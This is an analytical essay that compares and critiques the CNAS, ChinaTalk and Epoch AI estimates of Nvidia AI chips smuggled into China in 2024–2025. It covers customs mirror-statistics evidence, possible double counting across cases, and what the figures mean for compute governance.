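For 2024, Zakaria used the CNAS median of 140,000 chips and counted each chip as one H100e, arguing that smugglers would concentrate on the best chips available. CNAS had assumed a less powerful mix, about a third of it A100s, each of which counts as 0.32 H100e. Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS estimate is about 103,000 H100e. Using that figure for 2024 would make ChinaTalk's total about 415,000 H100e.

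Zakaria ran a new simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000. The median had been 240,000 before the Super Micro indictment led him to raise the lower bound. This one case moved the estimate by 30%, and he warns that the next one could do the same.

His range for 2024 and 2025 together, 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e, needs correcting because he added the two low ends (17,500 and 176,000) and the two high ends (780,000 and 565,000). This gives a correct 90% interval only if the errors for the two years always go in the same direction and to the same degree. Otherwise the interval should be narrower.

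### The estimates side by side

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI, which converted the other estimates to compare them with its own. All intervals are 90% intervals except Grunewald and Aird's, which is 95%.

| Estimate | Period | Chips: median (interval) | H100e: median (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, conditional forecast | 2025 | 5,500 (150–200,000) | Not given |
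| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| ChinaTalk, with CNAS for 2024 | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
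| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in H100e. The gap is wider in H100e because the two totals are based on different assumptions about which chip models were smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips made up about 83% of the 2024 total, compared with 67% in the CNAS model, and that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. By its count, the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, but the total in H100e tripled.

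The estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Grunewald co-wrote both 2023 forecasts and the CNAS estimate. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, the mistake affects all the later totals.

### Epoch AI's resale route

Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and has to end up with somebody in China, so in principle one can count at either end and get the same answer. (If a Chinese company buys through its own shell company, Epoch AI treats the handover between them as a resale.)

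Epoch AI's resale method starts in China and, for 2024, uses the same ranges as CNAS. Those ranges gave 118,000 chips in the hand calculation. Epoch AI then allows for chips that bypass the vendors a reporter could find, for instance because the end user arranges the import itself. It assumes that vendors and brokers handle about 82% of the trade (90% interval 57% to 96%), which raises the estimate to about 144,000 chips (118,000 divided by 0.82).

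The 82% is a judgement, which Epoch AI supports by noting that all the known diversion cases involved middlemen. But a company that smuggles chips for its own use has no reason to advertise, so such cases would be the hardest to discover. At 57% the total would be about 207,000 chips, and at 96% about 123,000, a much smaller range than the one from sales per vendor.

Epoch AI also let sales differ between vendors, whereas CNAS drew one average sales figure and applied it to every vendor. A shared factor in Epoch AI's model still moves the whole market up or down. Letting vendors differ tends to raise the total, because a few large vendors can sell more than all the small ones combined. With a lognormal range of 204 to 12,000, the median vendor sells about 1,565 chips a year, but the mean is close to 2,700. If vendors varied independently, 75 of them would sell around 200,000 chips. The total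 from Epoch AI's model falls between that and the 118,000 from the simpler method.

There was less reporting on the number of vendors in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range to between 20 and 200. It also raised its upper estimate of sales per vendor for April to July, the months after the H20 restriction, to allow for sellers as big as Gate of the Era. That reseller's reported sales of almost $400 million would be roughly 9,500 chips at about $42,000 each. At that pace, it would sell 38,000 chips in a year, just under the annual rate of 40,000 that Epoch AI used as its near-maximum for those months.

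For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale route gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI also publishes quarterly figures, but these can't show whether smuggling grew during 2024. Epoch split its annual total between quarters according to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier, so the increase from about 18% of the year's smuggled chips in the first quarter to 33% in the last is an assumption.

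### Epoch AI's diversion route

The diversion estimate starts with Epoch AI's cases of alleged smuggling, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case makes up about 141,000 of these and Megaspeed's missing chips about 111,000, together 89% of the total. The other ten cases account for just under 30,000.

Some of these allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that China received $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of the Super Micro servers and anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, assuming a median accuracy of 80%.

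The middle of each range is about 106,000 H100e for Super Micro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. Adding the smaller cases brings the total to 190,000, and 80% of that is about 150,000 H100e. So under Epoch AI's assumptions, only around half of the alleged compute is likely to have been correctly identified as smuggled.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggled chips that journalists or authorities have found out about. If they have found a quarter, the true total is four times what they found. The result depends enormously on this one number:

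| Detection rate | Implied total through 2025, in H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 33% | 450,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of this route gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The hand calculation covers nearly the same range when only the detection rate changes, from 80% to 10%. Uncertainty about who diverted which chips, and whether the chips arrived, therefore adds little to the width of the range.

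Epoch AI's main text gives a detection rate of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The footnote is probably closer to what the model used, because a lognormal distribution over 10% to 60% has a median of 24.5%, while one over 10% to 80% has a median of 28%. The discrepancy hardly affects the median, but it matters at the low end of the smuggling estimate, where a detection rate of 60% implies about 60,000 more H100e than a rate of 80%.

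The true total seems likely to be above 300,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's description of this as "almost certain" is too strong. Credible allegations cover 150,000 H100e, so a total above 300,000 requires a detection rate below 50%. That isn't almost certain, because this method's 90% interval for the total extends down to 180,000.

### Is a quarter a reasonable guess?

Nobody has measured the detection rate for AI chips, so Epoch AI drew on rates for other offences, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling, where the authorities mostly learn only about the shipments they seize. When investigators catch a company that has been diverting servers for a year, its records can also reveal earlier shipments, which count as detected even though the chips are long gone.

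This is a good argument for a higher rate than in the drug trade, but a weaker one for 25% in particular. Tax agencies can audit a random sample of returns to learn roughly how much evasion their ordinary work misses, and companies have auditors, shareholders and former employees who may notice fraud. No one has inspected a random sample of exported AI chips, and much of the evidence is in China, where US officials can do little investigating.

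Some features of the chip trade, however, should make smuggling easier to detect. Resellers in China advertise openly. Servers are heavy and use a lot of electricity, and nearly all the chips come from one company, which has some contact with its larger customers. Large schemes should also be easier to discover than small ones, since they involve more people and more conspicuous orders. This matters because the model uses the share of smuggled chips that investigators have found, not the share of smugglers. Investigators could miss nine out of ten smugglers and still know about most of the chips if the tenth handled most of the trade.

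Documents alone evidently show very little of the smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants moved 38 times that value in three weeks. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, partly because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents, which would miss a server that a smuggler had relabeled as something else.

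The detection rate also changes over time. Until March 2026, the public did not know about the Super Micro allegations, which make up half of the H100e in Epoch AI's database. If the true total is 660,000 H100e, the share in public allegations rose from about 21% to 43% when prosecutors unsealed one indictment. BIS had placed a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before then, and other investigations may still be secret.

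It is hard to say how much a newly discovered case should change the estimate. With a fixed detection rate of 25%, a credible new case of 10,000 H100e adds 40,000 to the total, because that rate implies three undiscovered chips for each one found. But the discovery could also mean that investigators are getting better at finding smugglers, in which case the total need not rise. The increase in ChinaTalk's median after the Super Micro news was reasonable given the size of the case. However, continuing to raise the estimate in proportion to every indictment would be a mistake, especially when the US government is putting more effort into finding these schemes.

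A random inspection could replace some of this guesswork. In 2023 CNAS proposed a registry of exported chips, from which BIS would pick some at random and ask the owners to produce them. The number of inspections it would need is

ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

where *S* is the number of exported chips, *N* is the number of missing chips that BIS wants to be able to notice, and *p* is the confidence it wants. For 1 million chips, 10,000 missing and 90% confidence, the answer is only 229. If BIS located all 229, it could be fairly sure that fewer than 10,000 were missing. If it could not locate some of them, it would have a direct estimate of how many chips had gone astray, though it would still not know how many of those were in China.

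Customs statistics offer another way to estimate smuggling without knowing the detection rate. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds a $3 billion discrepancy.

### Why the combined median is 660,000

Epoch AI's two routes have medians of 530,000 H100e (the diversion route) and 700,000 H100e. Its combined median is about 660,000, which is above the halfway point of 615,000. One would expect it to be somewhat below, because Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion route on the grounds that indictments contain specific quantities.

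The reason is that Epoch AI averages the individual draws from the two simulations, not their medians. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and one high draw is enough to pull up an average. Suppose that each route could give only three equally likely results: 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million. The nine equally likely pairs of draws would have averages, in thousands, of 300, 400, 400, 500, 650, 650, 750, 750 and 1,000. The median of those averages is 650,000, although the median for each route is 500,000.

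The same effect explains why Epoch AI's medians for 2024 and 2025 add up to 639,000 H100e, while its median for both years together is 663,000.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because two extreme draws rarely happen together. In the example, each route gives 1 million a third of the time, but the average is that high only a ninth of the time. Epoch AI's combined interval starts at 290,000 H100e, while the separate routes start at 180,000 and 230,000. The errors in the two routes are probably related to some extent, because the routes share several cases and both rely on what the same journalists found. The narrowing assumes that the errors are unrelated, so the low end of 290,000 is less certain than it appears.

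The effect on the median is less of a worry. The geometric mean of 530,000 and 700,000, which is the natural middle of two lognormal estimates, is about 610,000. A difference of 50,000 H100e is small when the interval extends to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly 3% of the world's AI compute. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes Nvidia as calling chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", which isn't far off as a share of the global total. But 3% was also about as much compute as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025.

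One day after the estimate came out, Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to its figures on who owns the world's AI chips (*Changelog*, 2026). Later versions of those figures are therefore not an independent check on the estimate.

### Evidence since April 2026

The largest uncertainty among the individual cases was whether Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China. Nvidia now says that most of them were never missing. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It has not said how many it found in those warehouses. Nvidia had also told US officials that it visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers, so its account is open to doubt.

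If Nvidia is right, the credible allegations in the hand calculation fall from about 150,000 to 107,000 H100e, and the total at a 25% detection rate falls from 600,000 to about 430,000. If all 50,000 chips went to China, the total rises to about 780,000.

The evidence in the Super Micro case has since become somewhat stronger. Grunewald identifies the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and notes that its $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This fits the prosecutors' claim that OBON could not have used most of the servers, and supports Epoch AI's assumption that at least half went to China.

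Grunewald cites a report in *The Information* that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That works out to about $31,000 per chip, the same as in the Super Micro case, so the two figures are at least consistent with each other. But the report relies on two anonymous sources who know Huang, and it is unclear how many of these chips Epoch AI has already counted under Megaspeed or other names, or whether all of them arrived by the end of 2025.

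If the 240,000 chips are real and mostly missing from earlier allegations, public allegations now cover close to 400,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 would then imply that very little smuggling has gone undiscovered, so the true number would probably be well above that estimate.

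## Do other kinds of evidence support the estimates?

Other evidence also suggests that smuggling is large, but it does little to narrow down the total. The most useful comes from customs records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in exports to China. If smuggling explains most of that difference, the Malaysian route carried roughly 76,000 to 103,000 chips, a sizeable part of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 for the same two years.

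Estimates of how much compute China uses are too rough to show how much of it comes from smuggled chips. The December 2026 indictment also suggests that Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. In the worst case, correcting for this might lower its median estimate of 660,000 H100e by about an eighth.

### The gap in Malaysian trade records

Most cross-border sales should appear twice in official statistics, as an export and as an import. Economists compare these two records, called mirror statistics, to find trade that one side has missed or that somebody has hidden. The method suits chip smuggling because a smuggler has reason to lie to only one of the two customs offices. China does not forbid the import, so the smuggler can describe the goods correctly to Chinese customs, but an accurate export declaration in Malaysia would give US investigators evidence of an unlicensed re-export.

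Juniewicz published this comparison for Epoch AI in September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over the two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz calls this gap "consistent with" more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. The cautious wording is appropriate because countries' customs records often differ for legal trade too.

Some of the usual reasons that import and export figures disagree are too small to explain why China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Import values normally include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but these typically add only a few per cent. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but this shifts only a few weeks' trade into or out of a two-year total.

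The two offices may have named different countries, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. China generally lists an import under its country of origin, while an exporting country lists the last destination it knows of. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, which resells it to a customer in China. China would record an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia would record an export to Singapore.

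Malaysia makes many servers of its own, and TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025) calls it a major hub for AI server production. Some of the servers could also have contained Nvidia chips that were legal to sell to China, such as the H20. China imported $18 billion worth of H20s, and less than a fifth of that would be enough to explain the whole gap.

If H20s caused the gap, it should have shrunk after the US restricted them in April 2025. If smuggling caused it, the gap should have grown instead, because the restriction increased demand for banned chips.

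Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship AI chips of US origin, which gives smugglers a further reason to lie to its customs officers, and some evidently have. In June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The servers were worth S$16.7 million, or about S$232,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

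The paperwork for a second shipment, worth US$12.2 million, described the servers as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). False labels like these would produce the kind of gap that Juniewicz found. But both seizures came after the period she studied, and the goods were bound for elsewhere in Asia, not necessarily China. It would take about 260 shipments of $12.2 million, or two to three a week for two years, to account for the gap.

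Malaysia received enough hardware to supply that many. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. The increase is weak evidence of smuggling, because buyers were also hurrying to get AI hardware before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect.

The number of chips that the $3.2 billion gap represents depends on the price importers declared in China. It would be 103,000 chips at the manufacturer's price of about $31,000 each, or 76,000 at the resale price of about $42,000. Either figure is plausible for one of several transit countries if the total is around 466,000, but also if it is 250,000 or a million.

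One also cannot add these chips to the cases in Epoch AI's database, because the two probably overlap. Megaspeed had data centres in Malaysia, and its 50,000 missing chips cost about $1.7 billion. If they all went straight from Malaysia to China, they would make up about half of the gap.

Epoch AI also uses customs records to estimate how the world's AI chips are distributed. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the compute added since 2022 at about 10%, including Chinese-made chips. The smuggling estimate from April implies a similar share, about 9% at the end of 2025, or 6% without the smuggled chips. This is only weak support, because the 10% figure dates from October 2026, after some legal H200 sales, and may itself include smuggled chips, which Epoch AI had by then added to at least one of its other datasets.

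### Traces of the chips in China

Chinese government procurement records show some banned chips reaching their final users. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the proper credentials. They cost about $30,000 each, which is close to the manufacturer's price. That is surprising if smugglers usually charge 1.5 to 2 times as much, although some of the chips may have been older models.

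These purchases are good evidence that smuggled chips reach public institutions, but a count of 56 chips is almost no help in estimating the national total. Large technology companies do not have to publish what they buy.

Researchers found "fingerprints" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Chips rented in another country could leave the same fingerprints as smuggled ones, so this finding doesn't prove smuggling. Tom's Hardware describes Chinese engineers who carried suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train models on rented servers there.

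### How much compute China uses

ChinaTalk approached the question from the demand side. The day after it published Zakaria's count of China's chips, a colleague of his estimated how many chips China would need for all the AI work it does. The calculation has four steps:

- **Running AI services:** 237,000 H100e of continuous work ÷ 55% utilisation ≈ 431,000 H100e
- **Training models:** 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip ≈ 128,000 H100e
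- **Minimum needed:** 431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 H100e, before rounding
- **Whole fleet:** 558,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The first step covers chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services. The 55% allows for chips that sit idle at night or between requests. For training, ChinaTalk started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added 50% for likely under-reporting, and guessed how many training runs other developers do. The final 20% is meant to allow for chips in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next run.

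Zakaria had estimated 2.7 million H100e by counting chips, and the two did not compare results until both had finished. The close match is still mostly luck, because the demand-side total would be 1.9 million if the last step used 30% instead of 20%, and 5.6 million if it used 10%.

The last step may also count some idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of China's chips that are working at any given moment, but applies it to 558,000 H100e, which already includes idle chips. The compute in use is about 271,000 H100e (237,000 for services and an average of 34,000 for training). Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e.

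This makes a large difference to any estimate of smuggling. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Subtracting this from 2.8 million leaves 1.6 million H100e, the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, while subtracting it from 1.4 million leaves 200,000, below the bottom of the range. In both cases, some of the remainder must be chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

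The minimum of 558,000 H100e is no more helpful, because China could have met it without a single smuggled chip.

### Did Epoch AI count the same chips twice?

Epoch AI's database lists the servers sold to Company-1 (141,000 H100e) separately from Megaspeed's missing chips (111,000 H100e). The December indictment alleges that Megaspeed also got Super Micro servers, which weakens one reason for listing the two separately.

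Company-1 and Megaspeed still appear to be different companies, but the same server could have passed through both. The count of missing chips starts from Megaspeed's recorded imports, so a chip would be in both totals only if Company-1 bought it from Super Micro and Megaspeed then imported it under its own name. Prosecutors allege instead that Company-1's servers went on to China and that Shao's orders kept Megaspeed's name hidden. A large overlap therefore seems unlikely.

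More likely, Megaspeed or its customers were behind some of Company-1's orders. Inquisitr reports that on or about April 1, 2025, Liaw allegedly thanked Shao for "bringing big business." The shipments to China that prosecutors put a value on, $510 million, began later that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) puts the scheme involving Shao at around $2.5 billion, the same sum as in the March indictment. Adding Shao's orders to Company-1's would be a mistake until prosecutors give a separate figure for them.

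Even complete overlap would not overturn the estimate. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also among Company-1's, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. In the hand calculation of Epoch AI's diversion route, removing Megaspeed lowers the result by about 29%, which would cut that route's median from 530,000 to around 380,000. The resale route would stay at 700,000, so the combined median might fall from 660,000 to about 580,000. The same reduction would apply if Nvidia has indeed found the missing chips, but it would apply only once even if both were true.

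Double counting is a bigger problem for the 240,000 chips in *The Information*'s report on Alice Huang. If that figure includes both Company-1's 80,000 chips and Megaspeed's 50,000, it adds only 110,000 chips, and the alleged total is about 267,000 instead of nearly 400,000. This overlap is more plausible because the indictment connects Megaspeed to the Super Micro case.

The remaining overlaps are small. The database also includes five sellers and brokers in China, who may have got their chips from companies elsewhere on the list, but they account for only about 3% of the alleged H100e. Overlap between the diversion and resale routes does not inflate the total, because Epoch AI averages the two.

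Epoch AI does not appear to have revised the estimate, in response to the new indictment or otherwise. In November 2026, its list of publications still gave the original date of April 29, although it marked another report as updated in September.

### Nvidia's account

Nvidia previously claimed that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia has since called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", accepting that some takes place.

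Jensen Huang made a similar shift in a single day, according to a Democratic lawmaker. On December 1, 2026, two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for 11 hours. In his prepared statement, quoted in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had complied with export law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. This is a political opponent's summary of a private interview, but the admission is believable because the Hao Global plea deal already pointed to the same conclusion.

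Nvidia's defence is mainly that the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed. BIS can tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says that it received no such letter and voluntarily stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. If officials had suspicions and did not share them, Nvidia has a fair complaint. However, Gioino notes that Commerce Department investigators had asked for Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed a month before the sales stopped, so the company had some warning.

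We can't tell from any of this how many chips reached China. Huang's belief that Megaspeed did not divert chips is weak evidence. According to the committee's Republican majority, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how Nvidia had vetted the company, or why it had stopped the sales. He also has a personal connection to the case. Oreskovic reports that he has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, although the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law, according to Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*.

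Nvidia's records of its visits to Megaspeed's warehouses would be much better evidence, especially if they showed how Nvidia's staff told working servers from dummies.

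## How much does smuggling matter, and why do AI governance researchers study it?

Smuggled chips probably supplied between a sixth and a third of the AI compute that Chinese companies had at the end of 2025, depending mostly on whether the total includes chips they rent abroad. Smuggled chips made up only about 3% of AI compute worldwide, too little to threaten the American lead. Smuggling also matters to AI governance researchers, who study how governments could steer the development of AI, because many of their proposals assume that somebody knows how many chips exist and who has them.

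### Smuggled chips and China's other compute

ChinaTalk's estimate for the end of 2025 covers all four channels through which Chinese companies get compute:

| Channel | H100e: median (90% interval) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million) | 32% |
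| Remote access | 1,026,000 (600,000–1.8 million) | 36% |

The total is about 2.8 million H100e. Zakaria gives a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, which is too wide because he again added all the low ends together and all the high ends together.

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales, while remote access is the hardest. Zakaria started with ranges for known clusters abroad, such as one that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters. He asked the four largest American cloud companies what percentage of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

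Epoch AI's estimate that roughly a third of China's AI compute was smuggled leaves out remote access. Its median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100e, and China imported legally or made roughly 1.2 million more, which puts the smuggled share at 35%. The share would be 19% at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and 57% at the high end.

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI disagree less about the smuggled share of China's AI compute than their figures of 16% and 35% suggest. Adding ChinaTalk's figure for remote access to Epoch AI's total lowers Epoch AI's share to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining difference comes from ChinaTalk's lower estimate of smuggling. In November 2026, Grunewald wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, close to the 52% that ChinaTalk's figures imply.

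These shares treat every H100e as equally useful, which probably understates the importance of smuggled chips for training. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) looks at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and finds that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. Many Chinese teams use Huawei's chips to run finished models and save their Nvidia chips for large training runs.

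ChinaTalk counts legal Chinese purchases of A100s, A800s and H800s, the Nvidia models best suited to training, as equivalent to about 217,000 H100s. It estimates that China has smuggled in twice that much compute, and Epoch AI estimates three times as much. Smuggled chips may therefore make up two-thirds to three-quarters of the Nvidia compute in China that is well suited to training. But a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, and many of the known sales involved a few hundred at most. Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

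Some of the compute in the "Chinese-made" row also came from evading export controls. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, for Huawei's shell companies after the controls took effect. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, with one die each, and 650,000 of the 910C, with two each, for a total of 1.9 million dies. TSMC could have made all of these but almost certainly didn't, because SMIC made some and some of TSMC's dies would have failed in assembly. Still, these Ascends account for over three-quarters of the compute in that row, and a narrow definition of smuggling excludes this route.

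### The forecast for 2026

The shares so far are of all the compute that China had accumulated by the end of 2025. Smuggling plays a much smaller part in Grunewald's forecast of the chips that China would add in 2026. His median forecast was the equivalent of about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At roughly 2.5 H100e per B300, the median is 800,000 H100e.

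About 60% would be legally imported H200s and 25% Ascends made in China. The last 15%, or 120,000 H100e, includes both smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made illegally for Huawei. Even if all of that 15% were smuggled, it would be a quarter of the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025. A fall in smuggling makes sense if Chinese companies can buy H200s legally, since they have less reason to pay a smuggler's mark-up. Companies that want Blackwell chips would still have to smuggle or rent them.

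Most of the legal imports did not reach the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and by November several large internet companies had each received about that many. If "several" means five, the mainland had received about 50,000, roughly a tenth of the 480,000 that Grunewald's forecast implies. If the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist and count as imports, the forecast was too low. However, Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales would cover only about 77,000 chips at $31,000 each.

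Huawei seems to have done better than Grunewald expected. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Grunewald's forecast implied the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s, because he expected production to be limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI's reconstruction suggests that Huawei partly avoided this shortage. Half of the chips use slower memory that is easier to get, and another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. The two forecasts are not fully comparable, since Grunewald counted Huawei's Ascend chips made illegally abroad separately.

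There is no good estimate yet of how many chips smugglers brought in during 2026, and the share depends heavily on that number:

| Assumptions for 2026 | Legal H200s | Huawei | Smuggled | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald's forecast | 480,000 | 200,000 | Up to 120,000 | Up to 15% |
| Mainland H200s only; smuggling as forecast | 50,000 | 880,000 | 120,000 | 11% |
| Mainland H200s only; smuggling as in 2025 | 50,000 | 880,000 | 480,000 | 34% |
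| Hong Kong stockpile included; smuggling as forecast | 650,000 | 880,000 | 120,000 | 7% |

The third row may be more accurate than the forecast, because few of the legal chips that were supposed to replace smuggled ones arrived. But Epoch AI notes that the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced smuggling.

### Why compute governance needs a count

Compute governance means controlling AI through the chips it runs on. Governments can control advanced chips more easily than algorithms and data, which people can copy, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Training a leading model takes thousands of them in a building with a large power supply. A government that knew where the chips were could work out who was able to train such a model, and could set conditions on buying more. Countries that agreed to limit AI training could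 also use chip counts to check that the others were complying.

All of this depends on a reasonably complete record of chips and their owners, and smuggling makes both parts of that record less reliable. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled compute is 1.3 million H100e wide, which is more than China's legal imports and domestic production combined by the end of 2025. Even if those two figures were known exactly, the estimate of China's total would still range from 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100e.

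It can matter more to know who owns the smuggled chips than exactly how many there are. An inspector checking an agreement to limit AI training would visit a list of data centres, and a cluster of smuggled chips would not be on it.

The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on China's AI computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and information about the clusters is opaque. It left China out of a chart of planned clusters. ChinaTalk argues that without a credible number, judgements about whether export controls work are only hunches.

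In 2023, before they had evidence of large-scale smuggling, researchers forecast that it could become a danger, and CNAS proposed random inspections to catch it early. By June 2025, CNAS was calling smuggling a national security priority in the title of a paper, about ten pages of which were recommendations.

DeepSeek released its R1 model between those publications, in January 2025. R1 performed close to the best American models, and DeepSeek had trained V3, the model R1 was built on, with surprisingly little compute. The timing is only weak evidence that DeepSeek's success made smuggling a priority for researchers, because American newspapers had already found the resale market in the summer of 2024, and CNAS built its 2025 estimate on their reporting. The evidence of the scale of smuggling would probably have been enough to make it a priority without DeepSeek.

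Interest in smuggling also rose unevenly. Six months after R1's release, Blablová and Rahman explained China's shortage of compute mainly by its difficulties with chip manufacturing and software. Their one sentence on smuggled Nvidia chips put the number in the tens of thousands. Nine months later, Epoch AI, which had published their article, estimated 169,000 for 2024 alone. ChinaTalk's 2026 article found that rented compute was an even larger unknown than smuggling, and called for rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

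### Do efficient models make smuggling matter more?

DeepSeek disclosed that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 2,000 H800s running for two months. The 1,776 chips in the Hao Global case could have done the same work in 65 days if installed together. The best argument that efficiency makes each smuggled chip matter more is that a single smuggling ring can supply enough chips to train a model this capable, and an error of a few thousand chips in a national count can hide an entire training run.

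DeepSeek's chips are a problem for this argument, though. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s while the chip was legal to sell to China, by ChinaTalk's count, and V3's training run needed less than 2% of them. Perfect enforcement against smuggling would not have prevented V3, and it would not prevent another developer from doing something similar with chips China already owns.

Sceptics of chip controls can go further. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, China will eventually reach that capability with whatever chips it has, and enforcement can only delay it. The length of the delay is easy to estimate roughly. Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed by a factor *g* every year, that China has *C* of usable compute, and that *S* of it came from smuggling. Without the smuggled chips, China would reach the same capability later by

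ln(*C* / (*C* − *S*)) / ln(*g*) years.

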